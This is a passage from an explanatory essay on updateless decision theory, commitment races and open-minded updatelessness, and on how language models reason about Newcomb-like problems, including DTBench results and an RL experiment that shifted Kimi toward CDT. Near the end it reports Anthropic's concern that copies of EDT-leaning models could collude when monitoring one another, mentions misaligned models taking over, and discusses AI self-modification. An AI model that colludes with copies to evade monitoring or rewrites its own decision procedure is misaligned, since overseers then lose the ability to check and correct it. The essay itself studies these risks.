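Digits of pi are an artificial case, but what another agent will do can also be a matter of calculation, so the question of which calculations to ignore also arises outside the mugging. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI explains why this question is hard in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). If an agent is uncertain only about things like coin flips, it can choose a policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. But if the later selves will know more mathematics, the first self has to hand control to a more capable agent that it does not understand.

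Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, study agents that are part of the world they reason about and much smaller than it. They note that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, but a real agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. There are also far more policies than acts. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations could see 1,024 sequences. If it has two possible acts after each sequence, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. An updateful agent would wait for the observations and then compare only two acts.

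The early self's beliefs are a problem too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the prior of such an agent "terrible". They work with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that becomes more reliable the longer it runs. Early on, its probabilities can be almost anything, so a policy chosen then would be arbitrary. By the time its probabilities are good, they may already reflect the facts the agent was supposed to ignore. As a compromise, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) suggests running the method briefly and using the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the later, better ones. According to the post, this handles several test problems but does not promise much insight. The post also leaves open how long the brief run should be.

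Demski and colleagues prove that, for an agent without these limits, UDT is reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would not gain by rewriting its own way of deciding. They assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour are worth the same. Every policy that involves self-rewriting behaves outwardly like some policy that does not, so rewriting is never strictly better. The proof applies to UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy in one calculation, and they acknowledge that no powerful agent could do this. To prove their theorems for Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time, they have to assume that there are no coordination failures like that of the two numbered copies. For agents with limited computing power, they offer only conjectures.

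Garrabrant had described the difficulty in 2021, in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Garrabrant partly endorses the view that updateless evidential reasoning is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warns that naively pretending to be one "leads to catastrophe". Demski asks which prior an updateless agent should use, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or just a series of half-coherent states of belief. Demski also considers it reasonable to think that updatelessness is "doomed" and that paying the mugger needs some other justification.

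### Dai's doubts

By the time of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai had also become unsure whether UDT was "even on the right track" and had mostly stopped working on decision theory to study metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. Dai suggests in the post that MIRI might have interested more academics by presenting UDT as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. Dai adds that this criticism is probably unfair, because Dai had apparently not raised it about MIRI's drafts.

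Dai lists several open problems for UDT. It doesn't accommodate selfish values, nobody knows how to make it updateless about logic, and nobody has settled how an agent should reason about what would happen if its algorithm returned a given output. UDT also assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should judge which other agents' decisions are linked to theirs. And when an agent is unsure which of many observers it is, UDT treats different ways of assigning probabilities as different preferences, without explaining where those preferences come from.

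The remaining problems involve other agents. Suppose that 90% of a large population are UDT agents and 10% are CDT agents, that nobody can tell them apart, and that random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

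while the CDT agents, who defect, average

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

The UDT agents still do better than the payoff of 1 they would get if everyone defected, but a CDT agent in this population has no obvious reason to become updateless. One commenter on Dai's post found the CDT agents' advantage no more puzzling than the fact that someone benefits from cheating when everyone else believes cheating is impossible. That explains the advantage, but it also weakens the claim that any agent would choose to be updateless if it could.

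Another commenter, who works on a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, thought later progress had supported UDT's recommendations in many cases, even if no existing formal version was right. Dai still considered most of the problems "wide open".

### Commitment races

Honest predictors who make offers based on coin flips are rare, but agents who can predict each other often face choices with the same structure. *Embedded Agency* gives a card game as an example. Alice draws a High or a Low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she holds a Low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob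 says one half and she loses 25 cents every time, so an updateless Alice keeps a Low card hidden.

Only Alice has anything to commit to in this game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The numbers below are the payoffs to you:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| You dare | 0 | −10 |

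If you visibly throw your steering wheel out of the window, the other driver can only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10. They swerve, and you get 0. Both drivers therefore have a reason to act first.

Suppose each driver has to decide, before looking at the other car, whether to throw away the steering wheel, and thinks there is a 3% chance that the other driver has already thrown theirs away. Suppose also that if both still had their wheels, both would swerve.

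- Throw it away: 0.03 × (−10) + 0.97 × 0 = −0.3
- Keep it: 0.03 × (−1) + 0.97 × (−0.5) = −0.515

Both drivers throw the wheel away and get −10. Each did what was best according to its prior, but the prior was badly wrong about the other driver. Committing looks better to any driver who puts the chance that the other will also commit below 1 in 19. An updateless agent can commit without throwing the wheel away. If its prior favours a policy of daring whatever happens, it will dare even when it can see that the other car is not going to turn.

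Reasoning about what the other driver will do can be as risky as observing it. If an agent works out that its opponent is certain to dare, it has a reason to swerve, and an opponent who expects this reasoning has a reason to dare. Agents may therefore want to commit before they have thought much. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) worry that early AI systems with general intelligence would commit before important possibilities had occurred to them. Their post comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving AI.

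Defenders of updatelessness point out that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It can always react to what it learns in the way its prior recommends, so learning cannot make its policy worse. But in a game of Chicken, the agent must still use its prior to decide whether its choice will depend on what the other driver does. If its choice does depend on that, the other driver can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent may crash. The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned, including the facts that a rival can exploit.

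Perhaps no decision theory removes this difficulty. As the infra-Bayesian commenter on Dai's post argues, any sane agent swerves when it plays Chicken against a rock with "straight" written on it. If an ideal theory produced a unique outcome in every game, two agents who followed it would do equally well against each other, by symmetry, so each would do worse than the rock does against a sane agent.

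### Agents that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's source code can make their commitments conditional. Suppose that each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before it chooses. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. In the game of Chicken above, both players might submit this program: "Swerve if the other program is an exact copy of this one. Otherwise, dare with a probability of 10%." The two copies both swerve and get −0.5 each. A player who switched to a different program would do worse:

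- Always dare: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1
- Always swerve: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.55

The small risk of a crash is enough to make bullying unprofitable, and neither player had to commit first.

However, a program that always dares and a program that always swerves are also in equilibrium, because the first player gets the best possible payoff and the second can only choose between −1 and −10. Reading code therefore makes a peaceful outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the players may race to be the first to submit an aggressive program. Testing for exact copies is also fragile, since a program that behaves identically but differs by one character fails the test.

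### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues ask what a committed agent should do when it thinks of something that would have changed its commitment. In their version of Chicken, a predictor moves first, foreseeing Alice's policy perfectly and responding in its own best interest. It dares if she would swerve on seeing it dare, which gives her −1, and swerves if she would dare regardless, which gives her 0. An updateless Alice therefore adopts the policy of always daring.

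Suppose that some predictors are crazy and dare regardless of Alice's policy. If the prior probability of meeting one is c, always daring has an expected value of −10c for Alice, while being willing to swerve has an expected value of −1. She should therefore be willing to swerve if c is greater than 1/10.

Alice may never have thought of crazy predictors. In that case she plans to dare, sees the predictor dare, which she thought impossible, and only then realizes that it might be crazy. Macé and colleagues call this *awareness growth*. In ordinary updating, by contrast, evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses the agent already had. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and dares. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the possibility, and switches to the best policy under that prior. If Alice is open-minded and thinks she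 should have treated the two types of predictor as equally likely, c is 1/2 and she swerves.

Open-minded Alice still does not update on what the predictor did. If she decides that c should have been 5%, always daring is worth −0.5 and being willing to swerve is worth −1, so she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare and swerved, so the one she faces must be crazy, and she drives into a certain crash. Anyone who thinks it irrational to take Left in Bomb will also think it irrational for Alice to dare here.

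Open-mindedness also lets rivals manipulate an agent. A normal predictor who knows that Alice would settle on 1/2 can dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0 against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both safe from this kind of exploitation and optimal under the revised prior. They prefer optimality, because an Alice who had thought of crazy predictors from the start would also have been willing to swerve.

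This defence works best if Alice eventually becomes aware of everything relevant. But a rival can choose which possibilities to bring to her attention and withhold others that would favour her. If several agents know that they can change each other's priors by acting crazily, each has a reason to do so first. Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example because a fixed policy is easier for others to predict and so is a more effective commitment.

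### Learning which prior to use

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an updateless agent has trouble learning even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Suppose a coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week, forever, because of that one toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week it would have paid on tails. If paying once is worthwhile under the prior, so is paying every week, and a UDT agent never stops. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for paying on behalf of a world that never existed.

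Demski's second example is Lizard World. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live on Earth and a 50% chance that it will live among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. A UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even once it knows there are no lizards there. The usual claim that UDT agents pay therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior gives them a strong enough reason to refuse. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities.

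A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have this problem too, since one might give up apples for life if it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski replied that an ordinary agent can at least find evidence against the god and lower the probability it assigns to that god. A UDT agent gives Lizard World the same weight even after finding evidence that it is on Earth.

Demski considers requiring that an agent eventually act as though it had updated on each fact it learns. Such an agent could pay Omega for a while and stop later. One objection is that an agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself to keep paying. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its prior. If you were programming an AI to use the human prior and had narrowed that down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, you would want the AI to find out which was right and then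 use it, instead of forever acting on a 50–50 mixture. People are in the same position with their own priors, so they have a reason to keep revising them.

The essay also sketches a way to limit what one possible world can demand of another, by treating the choice of policy as a bargain between them. Suppose that the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. Instead of adding up expected values, the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, a standard solution to bargaining problems:

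| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski calls this a toy analysis. It doesn't explain why the tails world would agree to a bargain in which it only loses, though Demski vaguely imagines the bargain as part of a larger deal in which each world sometimes benefits.

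One critic in the comments denies that any general solution exists, because an agent that updates can be harmed by what it learns, an agent that doesn't is stuck with its prior, and an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski thinks an agent can get some of both benefits by paying on some occasions and not on others. The critic replies that this only divides the decisions into two groups, and that the agent must still give up one benefit or the other in each decision. The critic would rather study which kinds of learning tend to be safe in the actual world than look for a rule that works under every prior.

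## Would AI systems become updateless anyway, and should developers make them so?

An AI that can rewrite its own code can change its decision theory, and a capable one might make itself updateless if that were advantageous. The resulting agent would not be a UDT agent, however, so the argument that developers need not settle the matter themselves is only partly right.

### What a self-modifying agent would become

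Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon and expects to play Newcomb's problem twice that evening, against predictors who are right 99% of the time. The first predictor scanned the agent in the morning and has already filled box B or left it empty. The second will scan it at one o'clock. Let p be the probability that the first predictor's box is full. Nothing the agent does at noon can change p, so it compares its possible successors like this:

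| Successor | Game with the morning scan | Game with the afternoon scan |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes in each game | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Takes one box in each game | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Takes both in the first, one in the second | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |

The third successor earns $1,000 more than the second, so the agent rewrites itself as the third. People on LessWrong call the result "Son of CDT". *Son of CDT*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says the successor takes one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite. It takes two if the predictor examined the original agent, even if the predictor worked out what the original would become. The cut-off depends on whether the rewrite can causally affect the prediction, not on when the box is filled. If a predictor copies the code in the morning, before the rewrite,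 and uses that copy to fill the box at midnight, the successor still takes two boxes, because the rewrite cannot alter the copy. Any agents that the successor builds keep the same cut-off.

This leaves the agent open to blackmail by anyone who copied its code before the rewrite. The rewritten agent will still pay, because refusing cannot change what the blackmailer has already read.

An EDT agent handles the morning scan better. It treats its choice of successor as evidence of what the first predictor forecast, so it rewrites itself to take one box in both games. But neither agent will rewrite itself to ignore something it already knows. Once either has seen the coin land tails in the counterfactual mugging, it would lose $100 and gain nothing by rewriting itself to pay for that coin, so it would rewrite itself to pay only for future coins.

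So CDT and EDT are not reflectively stable for an agent that foresees such problems and can easily rewrite itself. It doesn't follow that the agent would adopt UDT, which also pays when the coin was flipped before the rewrite. The theorem by Demski and colleagues shows only that an ideal updateless agent would stay updateless, not that other agents would become updateless. The fact that an agent would rewrite itself to pay also doesn't settle whether paying is rational. An agent that expected large rewards for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet would rewrite itself to do that, but nobody counts this in favour of choosing alphabetically.

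Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, thinks that partial updatelessness is all one should want. An EDT agent that chose policies using everything it currently knew would succeed at Newcomb-like problems to the extent that it had anticipated them. UDT also requires the agent to honour every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, and Wyeth found that its supporters disagreed about how early. In the strongest version, the agent reasons as if it had not yet been created and knew nothing about the universe. Wyeth writes that he "just would not build a robot that way", because it might follow a stupid strategy forever after once being wrong about mathematics.

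Wyeth concedes that his alternative has a related weakness. An EDT agent that can rewrite itself from the start may do so while it still knows almost nothing, and its early mistakes would become permanent. It might also rewrite itself repeatedly and end up with a policy nobody can understand. Wyeth answers that it is unsafe to let any new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the damage. When an AI first becomes able to bind itself is therefore an important design choice for developers, because the AI will be updateless about whatever it believes at that point.

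In the comments, Wyeth and another user argued over whether an agent could have a reason to be updateless from the start. If every mathematically possible universe exists, then the world in which the coin landed heads is as real as this one, and an agent that cares about that world has a reason to pay even after seeing tails. Wyeth gave such hypotheses a probability of about 33%, but thought that a superintelligence would probably see that they were false, and that agents who cared only about our universe would outcompete the rest. The other user could not see how even a superintelligence would rule the hypotheses out, and Wyeth moved slightly towards that view. If the other user is right, whether an AI becomes fully updateless depends on what it cares about as well as on how it reasons.

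Self-modification can also change what an agent cares about. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that values which refer to the agent itself are not reflectively consistent. A selfish agent that expects to be copied may want its future copies to share, but once they exist, each copy wants everything for itself. The original therefore has a reason to remove its selfishness before it is copied.

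### What language models favour

Language models get their dispositions from training, whatever an ideal agent with access to its own code would do. The main test of how they reason about these problems is DTBench, which grew out of a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The 407 capability questions have objectively correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

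The 2024 work found that models which understood decision theory better also agreed more with EDT. Anthropic reported the same pattern among its recent models in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one model with different safeguards). Anthropic also found that agreement with EDT rose when a model spent more computation on its answer, although the DTBench team thought its own results on this were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

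In 2026 the team found that DTBench capability and the tendency to reject CDT's answers had a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all models. This could be because all models favour EDT equally and the weaker ones apply it badly. To test this, the researchers grouped questions about the same scenario and controlled for how well each model understood it. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude.

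The cause is unknown. For Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the attitude just as well as capability does, also at 0.97, so anything else that Anthropic changed steadily could produce the same trend. Several commenters suspected that its newer models had learned from more text from LessWrong or influenced by it.

The larger problem is that DTBench barely measures updatelessness. Its attitude questions mostly distinguish CDT from EDT, and FDT and UDT give the same answer as EDT on most of them. As in the surveys of philosophers, a preference for one-boxing does not show whether the respondent is updateless.

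Anthropic's transcripts distinguish the theories slightly better. In 102 of them, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic infers that the model may really be leaning towards FDT. In one of these cases, the letter about the investor's scandal, Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it had also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted the expected answer. In all 102, FDT agreed with at least one of CDT and EDT, so none was like the counterfactual mugging, in which only the updateless theories recommend paying.

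The tables of contents in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list no decision theory evaluation.

### What models say and what they do

When researchers asked directly which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. But naming a theory is much easier than acting on it, and in experiments other models have behaved in ways that no single theory would produce.

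Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When they were told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven samples out of ten, then less as similarity rose further, until it always defected again. Haiku's pattern is hard to justify on any decision theory, since even an evidential reasoner has more reason to cooperate as the other player becomes more like itself.

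The wording also affected cooperation. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same relationship as a degree of difference. Three cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to get points for themselves and seldom mentioned the other player's welfare.

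Newcomb's problem itself shows similar effects. On one set of philosophical questions, Fable 5 took two boxes by default and one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus of philosophers. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all chose one box. The tester then replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001, and only DeepSeek's and Kimi's models switched to taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the switch is correct:

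- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01

CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend taking two boxes at these stakes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated roughly these figures and still chose one box. Some of the apparent support for one-boxing may therefore come from memorization of the famous answer.

### Training a model towards CDT

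An experiment from August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, shows how training could push a model's views the other way. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn high grades, on Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi played against another instance of itself that had the same prompt. These are its points:

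| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

For each prompt the experimenters drew 16 samples. They graded each one by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade stood above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 samples cooperate and 4 defect:

- Grade of a cooperator: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47
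- Grade of a defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75 and cooperators score below it, so training encourages defection and discourages cooperation. The same happens in every mixed group, because a defector faces nearly the same opponents as the cooperators and gets more from each of them. This comparison holds the other players' choices fixed, as a CDT agent does when it decides. When all 16 samples cooperate, each earns 1, but none beats the average, so training doesn't reinforce cooperation. Training ends with every sample defecting and earning 0.

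None of the prompts mentioned decision theory, but the effect spread to Kimi's abstract opinions. In 1,000 samples after training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor and eight involved several parties. When asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none.

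The experimenters designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, though there could be far more such training, and deliberate training in the other direction might easily cancel that pressure. They have no good estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

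Defecting in these games also doesn't always indicate causal reasoning. If Kimi knew for certain that it cooperated 90% of the time, it would learn nothing new about its copy from a single choice. Cooperating would then earn 0.8 points on average and defecting 1.8, so an EDT agent would defect too. One commenter who prefers FDT thought FDT should probably also recommend defecting in this case.

The experimenters connect their result to a 2021 proof about agents that learn a value for each act by trial and error. When rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act, such agents can settle only on the kind of policy CDT would endorse. Group grading also seems likely to work against updatelessness in the case of the transparent boxes. Among samples that all see a full box B, those that take both boxes earn $1,000 more than those that leave box A, so the grading would reinforce taking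 both. An AI trained this way would move away from updatelessness unless it became able to reason about its own training or to rewrite itself.

### What should developers do?

A developer who had settled on the right decision theory would still have to build a system that follows it, a separate problem that Oesterheld raises in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019). The most direct proposal is to add an explicit discussion of functional decision theory (FDT) to the constitution Anthropic published in 2026, which sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. The reviewer who proposed this called it the most important available improvement to the document. The reviewer holds that FDT is correct despite its open problems, and that Anthropic already relies on it implicitly by treating Claude well where Claude and later models can observe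 it, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

A critic replied that telling Claude to follow FDT exactly would probably be dangerous, because nobody has a version precise enough to follow. Dai, Garrabrant and Demski have all described central parts of the theory as unsolved. The critic suggested that the constitution instead explain what a good decision theory needs to get right, such as the link between the choices of two copies of an agent. This is the safer proposal, since a model would not have to fill the gaps in FDT with its own guesses and then treat the result as binding.

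Much of the practical case for steering models away from CDT is unrelated to updating. Some researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research who worked on DTBench worry that AI companies will train systems towards CDT without noticing. Anyone who could predict such systems could exploit them, and the systems would cooperate badly with copies of themselves and with others. An EDT agent avoids most of these problems while updating in the ordinary way.

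Cooperation between copies also has a drawback. Anthropic warns that models disposed to EDT may be harder to use as monitors of one another, because they could cooperate without communicating. A developer who has one copy of a model check another's work needs the first copy to report what it finds. The Kimi experimenters add that some ways of taking over might be harder for misaligned models that follow CDT, but that such models might be more likely to fight turf wars with other agents inside a company's systems.

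MIRI's stated reasons for studying decision theory apply whether or not any particular AI is made updateless. Its researchers argued in 2014 that the builders of a highly capable system need to understand why its algorithm should make good decisions in situations they did not anticipate. Someone who cannot formally define the best decision, even using a process too large to run, is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2018 that puzzles about updatelessness, counterfactuals and coordination point to gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. These arguments support further research and count against building an answer into AI systems while the gaps remain.

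Developers could instead leave the question to later systems that reason better than people do. Cooper and colleagues built their index partly because they hope AI will help with problems that experiments cannot settle. But an AI judges proposals for changing itself by the theory it already has. Son of CDT would keep neglecting predictions made before its rewrite, and by its own theory this would not be a mistake. Training can also shift a model's opinions on the subject unintentionally, as the Kimi result shows. Keeping the question open would therefore take work, such as measuring these opinions during training and correcting accidental drift.

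Sceptics think the subject is marginal to alignment because a better decision theory does not give an AI better goals. Schwarz also expects Newcomb's problem almost never to arise. However, Kundu and colleagues observe that AI agents already meet others built on the same model, so games against a near-copy are becoming ordinary. This is a good reason to care about CDT and EDT, but a weaker reason to care about updatelessness. In practice, updatelessness is most likely to make a difference in situations involving threats and unenforceable promises.

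Those examples suggest making only limited commitments. An AI could refuse blackmail and keep its side of bargains like the hitchhiker's, while updating normally about everything else. Wyeth thinks it makes more sense for an agent's commitments to date from a time when it knows at least the basic facts about the universe, and one commenter on that post would let the informed agent decide when to defer to its more ignorant earlier self. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* goes further by keeping the agent updateless but letting it revise its prior. A short list of commitments limits the harm a bad prior can do, and developers can test whether a model keeps them. However, an AI with such a list would not get the mugger's $10,000 if nobody had thought to include that game.
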